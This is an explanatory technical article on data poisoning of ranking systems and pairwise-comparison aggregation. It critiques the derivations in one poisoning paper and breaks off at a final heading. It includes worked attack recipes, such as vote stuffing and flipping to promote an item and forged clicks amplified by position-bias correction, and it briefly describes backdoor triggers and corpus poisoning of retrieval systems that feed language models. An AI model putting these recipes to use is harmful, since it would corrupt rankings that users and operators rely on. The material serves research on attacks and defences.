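# Data Poisoning Attacks on Learning-to-Rank Systems

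## How ranking models learn and how their training data can be corrupted

A learning-to-rank system is a program that sorts items by a rule it has learned from data. Such systems order web pages in search engines, products in online shops and films on streaming services. The data are records of what people judged, preferred, rated or clicked. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds, deletes or alters some of those records so that the system learns a different rule and ranks items in an order that suits the attacker. The attacker doesn't need access to the program. A simple example is a seller who opens fifty accounts and uses each one to give its own product five stars. Most of the research concerns more sophisticated attacks, in which the attacker computes which records to change.

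### The scoring function and its losses

Almost every ranker uses a scoring function to give each item a number, then sorts the items from highest to lowest. *TF-Ranking* (Pasumarthi, Bruch and colleagues, 2018), a paper on Google's open-source library for building rankers, explains that rankers work this way because a list has far too many possible orders to search directly. Ten items can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

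In web search, the function takes as input a description of a query and a document together. One public Microsoft dataset describes each such pair with 136 numbers, according to *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini, 2023). These include how often the query's words occur in the page, how many links point to it and how many slashes its address contains. A film recommender can work the same way, with a user's profile in place of the query.

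Training adjusts the function's parameters to minimize a loss, a measure of error on the training data. A loss that directly measures the quality of the final order works badly with gradient methods, because a tiny change in one score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Designers therefore use smoother substitutes, which fall into three families. In what follows, $s_i$ is the score of item $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

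A pointwise loss treats each item alone. With labels of 1 (relevant) and 0 (not relevant), a common choice is

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(s_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i)) \,\big].$$

A pairwise loss looks at two items at a time. The pairwise logistic loss is

$$\sum_{i,j:\; y_i > y_j} \log\big(1 + e^{\,s_j - s_i}\big),$$

where the sum runs over every pair in which $i$ has the higher label. If the model already scores $i$ three points above $j$, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss; if it scores $j$ three points above $i$, the pair adds about 3.05. Only differences between scores appear, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, a property for which *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) uses the term "translation-invariant".

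A listwise loss takes the whole list at once. The softmax version is

$$-\sum_i y_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The effect of a false label depends on the loss family. Suppose a list has ten documents, one of them relevant, and an attacker relabels one of the other nine as relevant. Under the pointwise loss, only one term changes. Under the pairwise loss, the false label creates eight false pairs and removes a true one. Under the listwise loss, it adds a term whose denominator contains every score, and this term pushes the relabeled document's score up and the other nine down.

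### Rankings with no features

Some rankings are based only on pairwise comparisons, such as voters choosing between candidates, tennis players winning and losing matches, or crowd workers picking the better of two advertisements. These examples come from *Poisoning Attack against Estimating from Pairwise Comparisons*, which Ma, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe as the first systematic study of poisoning against such data. Fitting one score per item to many pairwise comparisons is called rank aggregation.

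The standard model is Bradley–Terry. In the notation of Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, each item has a utility $u_i$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \sigma(u_i - u_j).$$

A gap of 1 between two utilities means that the stronger item wins about 73% of the time. The negative logarithm of the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $\log(1+e^{u_j-u_i})$, which is one term of the pairwise logistic loss with $u$ in place of $s$. So fitting Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood is the same calculation as training a ranker with the pairwise logistic loss, except for where the scores come from. A linear ranker computes $s_i = w \cdot x_i$ from a feature vector $x_i$ and weights $w$ that all items share. If item $i$'s feature vector has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros everywhere else,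 the score becomes $s_i = w_i$, so each item has its own free parameter.

Other models fall between the two. *Ranking with Features* (Saha and Rajkumar, 2018) extends Bradley–Terry with item features and shows that ranking well then takes fewer comparisons, because each comparison also provides information about related items. The reward model, a scoring function for text that developers use to train language models, is at the far end. It replaces $u_i$ with $r(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is a prompt together with one response and $r$ is computed by a neural network. As Fang and colleagues point out, a shared function like this can predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared. For the same reason, a false comparison can affect more items, because it changes the shared weights and therefore the scores of items that were never in the data.

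In a ranking model without features, a false comparison directly changes the scores of the two items compared and affects other scores through chains of comparisons. Suppose A beat C in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beat C in 55 of 100, and nobody compared A with B. The fitted scores of A and B exceed C's by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$ and $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.20$, respectively, which gives the order A, B, C. An attacker who wants B on top can add six votes for B over A. If the system never offers that pair, the attacker can instead add thirteen votes for B over C, or just ten for C over A, which promote B without involving it. An attacker who can rewrite stored votes can get the same result by flipping six of the 45 votes for C over B.

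### Who can write to the training data

Expert labels are the hardest records to forge. Bruch and colleagues report that large web search engines employ thousands of quality raters who work from detailed guidelines. To forge their labels, an outsider would have to become a rater, corrupt one, or break into the store of labels. But experts are expensive, and for many uses, such as searching someone's private email, they can't be used at all. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) also note in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that experts usually judge only the most promising documents in a collection, and that all the others are then treated as irrelevant.

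Comparisons may come from the same paid raters, but also from crowd workers and from open polls that anyone can join by signing up. Anyone with an account on the platform can submit ratings. In the literature on recommender systems, the attacker usually controls a group of fake users, whose invented behaviour goes into the training set along with everyone else's. Clicks are the most exposed, since on many sites a person or a script can produce them just by loading a page.

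Clicks are also the hardest records to interpret because of position bias: people click on what they see, and they mostly see the top of the list. Joachims and colleagues assume that a user clicks a result only if the user examines it and finds it relevant. In the simplest version of their model, examination depends only on rank, so a relevant result at rank $r$ is clicked with probability $p_r$, which decreases down the page. Treating every unclicked result as irrelevant would therefore penalize documents for having been low on the list. To correct for this, they weight each click by $1/p_r$. If users examine the tenth result one time in twenty, a click there counts twenty times as much as a click on a result that everybody examines.

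This correction is valid for honest users, and the estimate is provably unbiased when the examination model holds. Forged clicks do not follow that model. An attacker's script can click the tenth result directly, and the correction then multiplies the click's effect by twenty. The later discussion of attacks on systems that learn while serving users covers click models, which describe in more detail what users examine and click.

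### Goal, knowledge and permitted actions

A description of a poisoning attack has to specify three things, and papers that differ on any of them are hard to compare. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the same three headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

An untargeted attack tries to make the ranking wrong in any way it can. A targeted attack tries to produce a chosen order, or to promote or demote a chosen item. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) associates untargeted attacks with rival platforms, which gain if all the recommendations get worse, and targeted attacks with vendors who want their own products to rise.

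An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker fully knows the training data and learning method, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and see the output. White-box attackers are not very realistic, but NIST notes that studying them tests a system against the worst case. Ma and colleagues consider two attackers who both know the stored comparisons and the ranking algorithm, but only the stronger one also knows the scores fitted to the clean data. Even the weaker one knows a great deal compared with an outsider attacking a shop.

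Assumptions vary most about what the attacker may do. The attacker of Ma and colleagues may add comparisons, delete them or flip their direction. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) allows the attacker to replace up to a fixed number of training examples with any data. Fake users can only add data. Deleting or flipping other people's votes requires write access to the database or control over the people who cast them, so results that rely on those actions apply less to open websites than to insider attacks. Wang and colleagues add two practical limits, money and the need to stay unnoticed. Any such limit is an attack budget, which can be measured in several ways.

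### The two-level problem

With those three things fixed, the attack becomes an optimisation problem inside which another one sits. Let $D$ be the clean data, $\mathcal{T}(D)$ the collection of all datasets that the permitted actions can produce from it, $L$ the training loss, and $H$ the harm. The attacker solves

$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)} H\big(\hat\theta(D')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(D') = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; D').$$

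The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training on the corrupted data $D'$. The outer problem is the attacker's search for the $D'$ that does the most harm after training. $H$ might measure the disagreement between the new order and the true one in an untargeted attack, or how high the chosen item ends up in a targeted attack. In part of the theory, $\mathcal{T}(D)$ is an uncertainty set containing every data distribution within a given distance of the observed one.

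Searching for an effective $D'$ is difficult because evaluating each candidate requires retraining the model. Attackers commonly alternate between training the model and slightly improving the poisoned records against it. Wang and colleagues and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) both describe attacks of this form. An attacker who cannot see the victim's model runs the same loop on a substitute they built and hopes that the poisoned records will also work on the victim's model.

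Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, reduce the two-level problem to one level by replacing the inner training problem with an equation. They study logistic regression with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ on the coefficients $\beta$. The penalty guarantees that training has exactly one solution, the point where the gradient is zero, so they can set the gradient to zero instead of retraining the model. They measure harm as the model's loss on the clean data alone, so the attacker gets no credit for examples that are merely hard to fit.

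The remaining problem is still hard because it contains products of the attacker's variables and the model's coefficients, so a solver can return an attack that is good but not the best. Costa and colleagues used local search to find attacks on eight classification datasets. These attacks lowered predictive performance in most cases, but it was still hard to prove that an attack was the worst possible. Similarly, nearly every computed attack shows that an attacker can do at least that much damage, but the maximum is unknown unless the method also supplies an upper bound.

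Costa and colleagues' method does not carry over directly to votes, even though Bradley–Terry is also a logistic regression. Their attacker adds a set number of points and can give each feature any value between 0 and 1, whereas someone stuffing a ballot chooses a whole number of votes for each pair.

### Two attacks that leave the scoring function alone

People often confuse data poisoning with two other ways of moving an item up a ranking. The test is whether the scoring function changes.

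It does not change when the owner of a page rewrites the page to please a ranker that has already finished training. This is the modern form of keyword stuffing. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, write it as a search for an edit $p$ to document $d$ that maximises

$$K - \pi_f(q, d \oplus p) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{Sim}(d, d \oplus p),$$

where $\pi_f$ is the position of the edited document for query $q$, $K$ is the length of the list, and the last term keeps the edited text close to the original. The ranker $f$ is fixed and nothing in the formula retrains it. NIST classes such attacks as evasion. Rank aggregation offers no opening for them, as Ma and colleagues observe: the items have no features to rewrite and there is no separate test phase, so the attacker has to go through the training data.

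The second attack, corpus poisoning, plants passages in the collection that a search system draws on, often a system that looks up text for a language model before it answers. In the threat model of *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker may insert or change a limited number of documents but cannot alter the parameters of the retriever, the reranker or the language model. *Led to Mislead* (2026) uses "corpus poisoning" more broadly, for corrupting "the training or retrieval corpus", which covers both attacks. A planted passage works as soon as the index includes it and stops working when someone removes it, while a poisoned training record has no effect until the next training run, and deleting it afterwards does not help until the operator retrains the model.

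Some attacks manipulate both the training data and the model's later input. A backdoor attack requires control of both. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to respond to a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and later puts that trigger into a document. Forged clicks could also affect both in a system that, like the Microsoft dataset, includes click counts among its features. They could raise a page's score at once and then, if the operator also derives labels from clicks, distort the next round of training.

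### Measuring the damage

Two measures recur in the experiments. Kendall's tau compares two orders of the same $n$ items by going through all the pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the attacked system returns A, C, B. The pairs A–B and A–C agree with the true order and B–C does not, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 \approx 0.33$. The order B, A, C also has one wrong pair and gets the same 0.33, even though it has the wrong item on top.

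Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, gives more weight to items near the top of the list. An item with label $y$ at rank $r$ contributes $(2^{y}-1)/\log_2(1+r)$, and NDCG is the list's total divided by the total for the best possible order, so it lies between 0 and 1. With labels 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the order A, C, B scores 0.96 and the order B, A, C scores 0.80. Small changes in NDCG can matter commercially. Bruch and colleagues cite a report that major revisions of the Bing search engine differ by a little over half a percentage point.

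A targeted attack can leave both numbers almost unchanged. If it moves one item from rank 50 to rank 1 in a list of 100 and keeps the rest in order, tau is still 0.98. For such attacks, the promoted item's rank before and after is more informative. All these measures also need a trustworthy reference order or set of labels. An operator who computes NDCG from the same forged clicks that trained the model may see no drop.

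## Theory of the worst case: choosing which comparisons to corrupt

An attacker corrupting a poll of pairwise comparisons has to decide how many votes to add or remove on each pair. Trying every possibility is infeasible because there are too many combinations. Fourteen candidates make 182 ordered pairs, and if the count on each can change by up to five votes either way, there are about $11^{182}$ corrupted polls to test.

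Ma and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the attacker's real aim, a wrong ranking, with an easier one, a large training loss. They also treat the votes as a probability distribution. This turns the attack into a problem in distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must work well even under the worst distribution in some set. Their derivation produces explicit formulas for the corrupted votes, but several of them don't follow from the steps before them. An example with three items shows how much difference that makes.

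### Votes as weights

With $n$ items there are $N = n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Let $w^0_{ij}$ be the number of people who preferred $i$ to $j$. These weights form a list of $N$ whole numbers, with zero for each pair that nobody voted on. Every permitted action changes this list. Adding a vote for $i$ over $j$ raises $w_{ij}$ by one, deleting one lowers it by one, and flipping one lowers $w_{ij}$ by one and raises $w_{ji}$ by one.

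The victim fits one score $\theta_i$ per item by weighted least squares:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{2M^0}\sum_{(i,j)} w^0_{ij}\, r_{ij}^2, \qquad r_{ij} = 1 - (\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

where $M^0$ is the total number of votes and $r_{ij}$ is the residual, the amount by which the scores miss a vote for $i$ over $j$. The model behind this loss makes the probability that $i$ beats $j$ equal to $(1+\theta_i-\theta_j)/2$, a straight line where Bradley–Terry has an S-shaped curve. Adding up the two directions of a pair shows what the ranker is after: it tries to make the gap between two scores equal to the winning margin as a share of the votes. A 10–0 result asks for a gap of 1, and a 7–5 result asks for a gap of 1/6.

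In a small example with three items, there are ten votes each for A over B, B over C and A over C, and no votes the other way. Each vote has a target score gap of 1, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, so the scores can't fit every vote exactly. The least-squares scores are 2/3 for A, 0 for B and −2/3 for C, which give each of the 30 votes a squared residual of 1/9. At these scores, a reversed vote would have a squared residual of 25/9 for B over A or C over B, and 49/9 for C over A.

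### Two attackers and an integer programme

The attacker picks a new list $w$ of whole, non-negative numbers under two limits:

$$\sum_{(i,j)} |w_{ij}-w^0_{ij}| \le b, \qquad \max_{(i,j)} |w_{ij}-w^0_{ij}| \le l.$$

$b$ limits the total change to the counts, and a flip adds two to that total. $l$ limits the change to any single count so that it doesn't look suspicious. Ma and colleagues also require $l$ to be no larger than either $b$ or the largest original count.

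Their "dynamic" attacker knows the clean scores $\hat\theta$ and chooses the $w$ that those scores fit worst:

$$\max_w \; \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,\big(1-\hat\theta_i+\hat\theta_j\big)^2 .$$

Their "static" attacker doesn't know $\hat\theta$, and so prepares for a ranker that will choose its scores as well as it can:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_w \; \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,\big(1-\theta_i+\theta_j\big)^2 .$$

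In both cases the ranker then refits its scores on the corrupted votes.

The two attackers differ little in what they know. The static attacker still has the stored comparisons and the ranking algorithm, and can run the algorithm on the comparisons to obtain $\hat\theta$. The difference matters only if the operator keeps some setting of the algorithm secret.

Ma and colleagues justify allowing fractional votes by citing the NP-completeness of integer programming, which means that no known method is fast on every such problem. The dynamic problem doesn't need such a method, because with $\hat\theta$ fixed, each extra vote on a pair adds that pair's squared residual to the sum. The attacker can therefore sort the ordered pairs by squared residual and add $l$ votes to each in turn until $b$ runs out. The same sort solves the inner part of the static problem for any trial $\theta$, and the outer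 part is then convex. The paper also requires that $w$ minimise some cost of tampering, but it leaves that cost unspecified and later drops the requirement. The hard problem is the one set aside at the start, in which the attacker foresees how the scores will respond to the corrupted votes.

### From counts to frequencies

The relaxation replaces counts with frequencies. Let $p_{ij} = w^0_{ij}/M^0$ be the clean frequencies and $q_{ij}$ the corrupted ones, which may take any non-negative values that sum to one. A separate parameter $\kappa$, the "toxic dosage", caps the corrupted poll at $(1+\kappa)M^0$ votes. An uncertainty set replaces $b$ and $l$, requiring the attacker to keep $q$ within a certain distance of $p$.

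For the dynamic attack the distance is the chi-squared divergence, and the set is

$$\frac12 \sum_{(i,j)} \frac{(q_{ij}-p_{ij})^2}{p_{ij}} \le \alpha .$$

Write $z_{ij} = \tfrac12 r_{ij}^2$ for the loss of one vote under the clean scores, $\bar z$ for its average over the clean votes and $V$ for its variance over them. The attacker maximises $\sum q_{ij} z_{ij}$, which is linear in $q$, inside a set with a quadratic boundary. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

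$$q_{ij} = p_{ij}\left[\,1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{V}}\,\big(z_{ij} - \bar z\big)\right],$$

and the loss rises from $\bar z$ to $\bar z + \sqrt{2\alpha V}$. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the same weights for small sets of a whole family of divergences, of which chi-squared is one member. The rise in loss is also a standard result: the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the worst case over a chi-squared set is at most the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It is exactly that when none of the new weights would have to be negative, a condition that *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) states as a minimum variance for a given radius.

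Those results come from work on defence, where a planner wants decisions that hold up even if the sample is unrepresentative. The formula limits an attacker because the shift on each pair is proportional to $p_{ij}$. A pair with forty votes moves twenty times as far as a pair with two votes and the same residual, and a pair with no votes doesn't move at all. A chi-squared attacker can therefore multiply existing votes but can't add an upset that no one has voted for.

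In the three-item poll, this makes the attack powerless. Only the three true pairs have votes, all with squared residual 1/9, so $V = 0$ and every reweighting has the same loss. Reweighting couldn't reverse the order anyway, because the fitted scores stay in the order A, B, C as long as each of the three pairs keeps some votes and nobody votes the other way.

### What the dynamic solver computes

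The procedure in the paper's supplement uses a different set. Ma and colleagues write the chi-squared limit as

$$\tfrac12\lVert q-p\rVert_2^2 \le \rho\,\lVert p\rVert_2^2 ,$$

which is an ordinary Euclidean ball ($\rho$ is their symbol for the radius here). The two conditions agree only when every $p_{ij}$ is equal. Since the list contains both directions of every pair, equal frequencies mean that every contest is a tie, and then there is no ranking to attack. On any other data the solver's ball is a replacement for the chi-squared one. It is a useful replacement for the attacker, because it allows votes on pairs that had none.

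Inside the Euclidean ball the solution is

$$q_{ij} = \Big(p_{ij} + \frac{z_{ij}}{\mu} - \eta\Big)_+ ,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero, $\eta$ makes the frequencies sum to one and $\mu$ makes the shift as long as the ball allows. The attacker moves frequency from pairs that the old scores fit well to pairs that they fit badly. The supplement has a minus sign in front of $z_{ij}/\mu$. It turns the maximisation of $\sum q_{ij}z_{ij}$ into a minimisation "for simplicity" without changing the sign of $z$, and the formula as printed therefore moves votes in the helpful direction.

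Sorting the losses takes on the order of $N\log N$ steps and a binary search finds $\mu$, so the computation is fast even for 100 items, which form 9,900 ordered pairs. But the search for $\eta$ also assumes equal $p_{ij}$, because it keeps running totals of the sorted losses and ignores differences in the clean frequencies. A general routine for projecting onto the set of probability vectors would remove this assumption.

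As a defense, the supplement's ranker also gives each comparison an extra term that can absorb an outlier. It penalizes the size of these terms, and the attacker includes the penalty in $z_{ij}$.

### The three-item poll under attack

The Euclidean attack starts from the six squared residuals, which are 1/9 three times, 25/9 twice and 49/9 once, with a mean of 17/9. Subtracting the mean leaves −16/9 for each true pair, 8/9 for B over A and for C over B, and 32/9 for C over A. The attacker adds a multiple of these differences, the step, to the clean frequencies, then multiplies the results by 30 and rounds to whole votes.

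With a step of 0.05, the true pairs each fall to $1/3 - 0.089 = 0.244$, or 7.3 votes, and the reversed pairs rise to 1.3, 1.3 and 5.3 votes. Rounding gives 7 votes for each true pair and 1, 1 and 5 for the reversed pairs. Refitting gives scores of 0.25, 0 and −0.25, so the order does not change, but the gaps between scores shrink by more than half.

With a step of 0.1, the true pairs fall to 4.7 votes each and the reversed ones rise to 2.7, 2.7 and 10.7, which round to 5, 5, 5 and 3, 3, 11. The scores of A, B and C become −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the order is now C, B, A. Most voters still prefer A to B and B to C, both by 5 to 3, but C's 11 to 5 win over A outweighs those two results. Before rounding, the fitted score of A is $(2/3 - 8s)/(1 + 8s/3)$ for a step of $s$, so the order reverses at exactly $s = 1/12$.

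That reversal takes 15 deletions and 17 additions, or 32 vote changes in a poll of 30 votes. It also breaks the original limit $l$, because the attacker adds eleven votes for C over A and $l$ can't exceed ten, the largest original count. Keeping $q$ near $p$ doesn't guarantee that the votes will respect $b$ and $l$ unless the attacker picks the radius with those limits in mind.

### A large loss is not a wrong ranking

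The table below shows how good this attack is compared with two polls that the solver did not produce. The loss column gives the average squared residual of the old scores on the new votes, which is the dynamic attacker's objective apart from a constant factor.

| Poll | A>B, B>C, A>C | B>A, C>B, C>A | Vote changes | Loss of old scores | New scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.67, 0, −0.67 |
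| Step 0.05 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 5 | 16 | 1.25 | 0.25, 0, −0.25 |
| Step 0.1 | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 11 | 32 | 2.44 | −0.10, 0, 0.10 |
| Cheapest reversal | 10, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 11 | 21 | 2.00 | −0.03, 0, 0.03 |
| Tie between A and C | 1, 1, 14 | 0, 0, 14 | 36 | 2.60 | 0.02, 0, −0.02 |

The last poll has the largest loss in the table, but the resulting order is still A, B, C. Its 14–14 tie between A and C is a poor fit to the old gap of 4/3, but a tie does not favor C over A. An attacker who chose polls by their loss would prefer this one to the poll that reverses the ranking.

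The poll with 21 changes has a smaller loss than the step of 0.1 and does the same damage for two thirds of the price. No cheaper reversal exists. At the least-squares solution, the gaps between A and each rival, weighted by the number of votes on each pair, add up to A's wins minus A's losses. If A comes last, every gap is negative, so A must have lost more often than it won. A starts with 20 wins and no losses, and each added or deleted vote changes that balance by at most one, so it takes at least 21 changes. (This poll also exceeds the cap of ten on one count. Moving the surplus vote to B over A and C over B costs one extra change.)

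The mismatch arises because the dynamic objective uses scores from before the attack. Ma and colleagues call the problem bi-level, but the attacker solves the inner problem, a fit to the clean votes, once and then treats the solution as a constant. The objective therefore does not depend on how the attack changes the ranker's output.

The supplement's version does loop, refitting the scores after each change of votes and recomputing the attack against the new scores, but that doesn't help here. Suppose the attacker has reversed the order with the step of 0.1. The true votes now fit the reversed scores worst, so a second round with the same radius moves all 30 votes back to the true pairs, as 4, 4 and 22, and refitting restores A, B, C. Further rounds would keep switching between the two orders. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by running a single round.

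### The static attack as a regression

The static attacker has no fixed scores to work against, so the formula for the chi-squared set doesn't apply directly. Ma and colleagues switch to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. This distance is useful because a duality theorem replaces the maximum over all distributions in the set with a minimum over a single number.

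They treat each ordered pair as one data point of mass $1/N$ and let the attacker change only its frequency, from $p_{ij}$ to $q_{ij}$, at a cost of $(q_{ij}-p_{ij})^2$. With such a restricted choice the Wasserstein ball reduces to something familiar. Because the loss is linear in $q$, splitting a data point gains nothing, and the limit becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_{(i,j)} (q_{ij}-p_{ij})^2 \le \alpha ,$$

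which is another Euclidean ball. So both attacks, as computed, use Euclidean balls, and the real difference is whether the scores stay fixed while the votes move. In this formula $\alpha$ is the square of the Wasserstein radius. The paper defines it as the radius itself, but multiplies the dual variable by $\alpha$ where a radius would have to appear squared, so a budget of 0.0001 in its results corresponds to a radius of 0.01.

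The duality takes a few lines. Write $z_{ij} = \tfrac12 r_{ij}^2$ again, now for whatever $\theta$ the ranker might choose. The theorem introduces a price $\lambda$ for moving frequency:

$$\max_q \frac1N \sum q_{ij} z_{ij} \;=\; \min_{\lambda > 0}\left\{ \lambda\alpha + \frac1N\sum_{(i,j)} \max_{q_{ij}} \Big[ q_{ij} z_{ij} - \lambda (q_{ij}-p_{ij})^2 \Big] \right\}.$$

Each inner maximum is a parabola in $q_{ij}$, with its peak at $q_{ij} = p_{ij} + z_{ij}/(2\lambda)$ and a height of $p_{ij}z_{ij} + z_{ij}^2/(4\lambda)$. Substituting leaves

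$$\lambda\alpha + \frac1N \sum p_{ij} z_{ij} + \frac{1}{4\lambda N}\sum z_{ij}^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $\lambda^* = \lVert z\rVert_2 / (2\sqrt{\alpha N})$. Putting that back gives the static attacker's whole problem as one minimisation over $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{(i,j)} p_{ij} r_{ij}^2 \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{N}}\,\lVert z\rVert_2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary fit to the clean votes. The second is a regulariser, a penalty that changes which scores win, and it covers every ordered pair equally, whether or not anybody voted on it. With $z_{ij} = \tfrac12 r_{ij}^2$ it equals

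$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{4N}\sum_{(i,j)} r_{ij}^4}\,.$$

### Squares where there should be fourth powers

The theorem in the paper has $r_{ij}^2$ under that root. The proof in its appendix follows the steps above, and it explicitly defines the vector inside the norm as half the squared residuals. Its formula for the best $\lambda$ in terms of that vector is correct, and so is the regulariser. The error comes in the last line, where the norm of half the squared residuals turns into the root of a quarter of the sum of squares. A norm squares its entries, and these entries already contain squares. The same slip recurs in the formula for $\lambda^*$, which should be

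$$\lambda^* = \sqrt{\frac{1}{16N\alpha}\sum_{(i,j)} r_{ij}^4}\,.$$

Part of the paper's interpretation still holds. Under either version of the penalty, a large $\alpha$ pulls all the scores together, because the sum over both directions of a pair is smallest when the two scores are equal. Ma and colleagues describe that limit as a poll in which every possible comparison appears with the same number of votes. But when the scores are close, the fourth-power penalty pulls them together six times as strongly as the printed one for the same $\alpha$.

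A second slip affects the corrupted frequencies themselves. The peak of each parabola gives

$$q^*_{ij} = p_{ij} + \frac{r_{ij}^2}{4\lambda^*} = p_{ij} + \sqrt{\alpha N}\;\frac{z_{ij}}{\lVert z\rVert_2}\,.$$

The paper's formula for $q^*$ omits the factor of ½ in the loss, so the solution becomes $p_{ij} + r_{ij}^2/(2\lambda^*)$, a shift twice as large as intended.

The derivation also omits the constraint that the $q_{ij}$ sum to one, and since every $z_{ij}$ is nonnegative, no frequency ever falls. Yet Ma and colleagues report that the attack removed true comparisons as well as adding false ones, so their program presumably rescaled the frequencies in a way the algorithm doesn't show.

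### The static algorithm, line by line

With the correct exponents and the missing ½ restored, the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the clean vote counts by their total to get the frequencies $p$.
2. Minimise the fit plus the regulariser to get $\theta^*_\alpha$, the scores that a ranker would choose if it expected the attack.
3. Compute the price $\lambda^*$ from the residuals of those scores.
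4. Shift each frequency by $r_{ij}^2/(4\lambda^*)$ to get $q^*$, so that the pairs that $\theta^*_\alpha$ fits worst gain most.
5. Multiply $q^*$ by $(1+\kappa)M^0$ to turn frequencies back into votes, after dividing $q^*$ by its sum if the dosage limit is to mean anything.
6. Round to whole votes, which can change the attack noticeably when the counts are small.

The attacker then submits the votes to the ranker, which fits ordinary least squares to them. The attacker uses $\theta^*_\alpha$ only to find the votes.

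The corrections change what the attack does to the three-item poll. By symmetry, the scores in step 2 are $t$, 0 and $-t$ for some $t$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and no extra dosage or rescaling, to isolate the effect of the formulas, the correct formulas give $t = 0.28$. The shifted frequencies round to 11, 11 and 10 true votes and 3, 3 and 5 reversed ones. Refitting to the unrounded frequencies gives exactly the step 2 scores, 0.28, 0 and −0.28, and the order of the items does not change.

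The printed formulas give $t = 0.54$ in step 2. After the oversized shift, the true votes are again 11, 11 and 10, but the reversed ones are 11, 11 and 21. Refitting gives scores of −0.13, 0 and 0.13, a complete reversal. The poll has also grown from 30 votes to 75, although a dosage of zero is supposed to keep it at 30. Before rounding, rescaling the poll to 30 votes would leave these scores unchanged, because least squares depends only on the proportions.

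The correct version preserves the order because this is a convex min-max problem, in which $q^*$ is the worst case for $\theta^*_\alpha$ and $\theta^*_\alpha$ is the best fit to $q^*$. Refitting to $q^*$ therefore returns $\theta^*_\alpha$, which is a compromise between the clean scores and equal scores. In the three-item poll, $t$ lies between 0 and 2/3 for every $\alpha$, so an exact static attack never reverses the order, whatever its budget. The printed formulas reverse it once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.004.

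A simple bound explains why the static attacker has little reason to reverse votes. If all the scores are equal, every residual is 1, so the best fit to any poll has an average squared residual of at most 1. The attacker reaches that maximum with a poll whose best fit gives every item the same score. Reversing all 30 votes would reverse the ranking, but the ranker can fit the reversed poll as well as the clean one, with an average squared residual of 1/9, so the attacker gains nothing under the min-max objective.

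Ma and colleagues nevertheless measured near-perfect reversals with their static attack. Those measurements are still valid, because they come from refitting the scores to actual corrupted votes. But they don't support the explanation that the attack found the worst distribution in a ball of radius $\alpha$. In the three-item poll, at least, the attack causes the reversal by overshooting that distribution.

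### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

The paper presents both attacks as games and proves that each has a "distributionally robust Nash equilibrium", a pair of actions from which neither player can reduce their worst-case loss by changing their action alone. The proof requires the loss to be continuous and convex in each player's action, the sets of actions to be closed and bounded, and the uncertainty set to be weakly compact, which is a similar property. It adds the two players' worst-case losses into one function and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that mutual best responses exist.

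The theorem proves only that an equilibrium exists, not that it is unique or that the algorithm finds it. It also doesn't determine how the items are ranked at equilibrium. The ranking could be perfectly correct, as it is in the exact static solution to the three-item poll.

In the static version of the game, Ma and colleagues give both players the same loss to minimise and replace the attacker's action with a constant, because they argue that the uncertain distribution already represents the attacker's influence. This leaves one player, who chooses scores against the worst votes in the set. An equilibrium is then just a set of scores with the smallest worst-case loss, and such scores exist because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum.

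Two further theorems bound the gap between the worst-case loss on a sample and on the population behind it, with error terms that shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. They describe how well a cautious ranker generalises, not how much damage an attacker does. Their $N$ is the number of independent random examples, whereas in the attack $N$ is the number of ordered pairs, which is set by the items and doesn't grow when more people vote. The supporting argument also uses distances between individual comparisons instead of frequencies, so the bounds don't transfer directly to the set that the static attacker searches.

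### Aiming at the order itself

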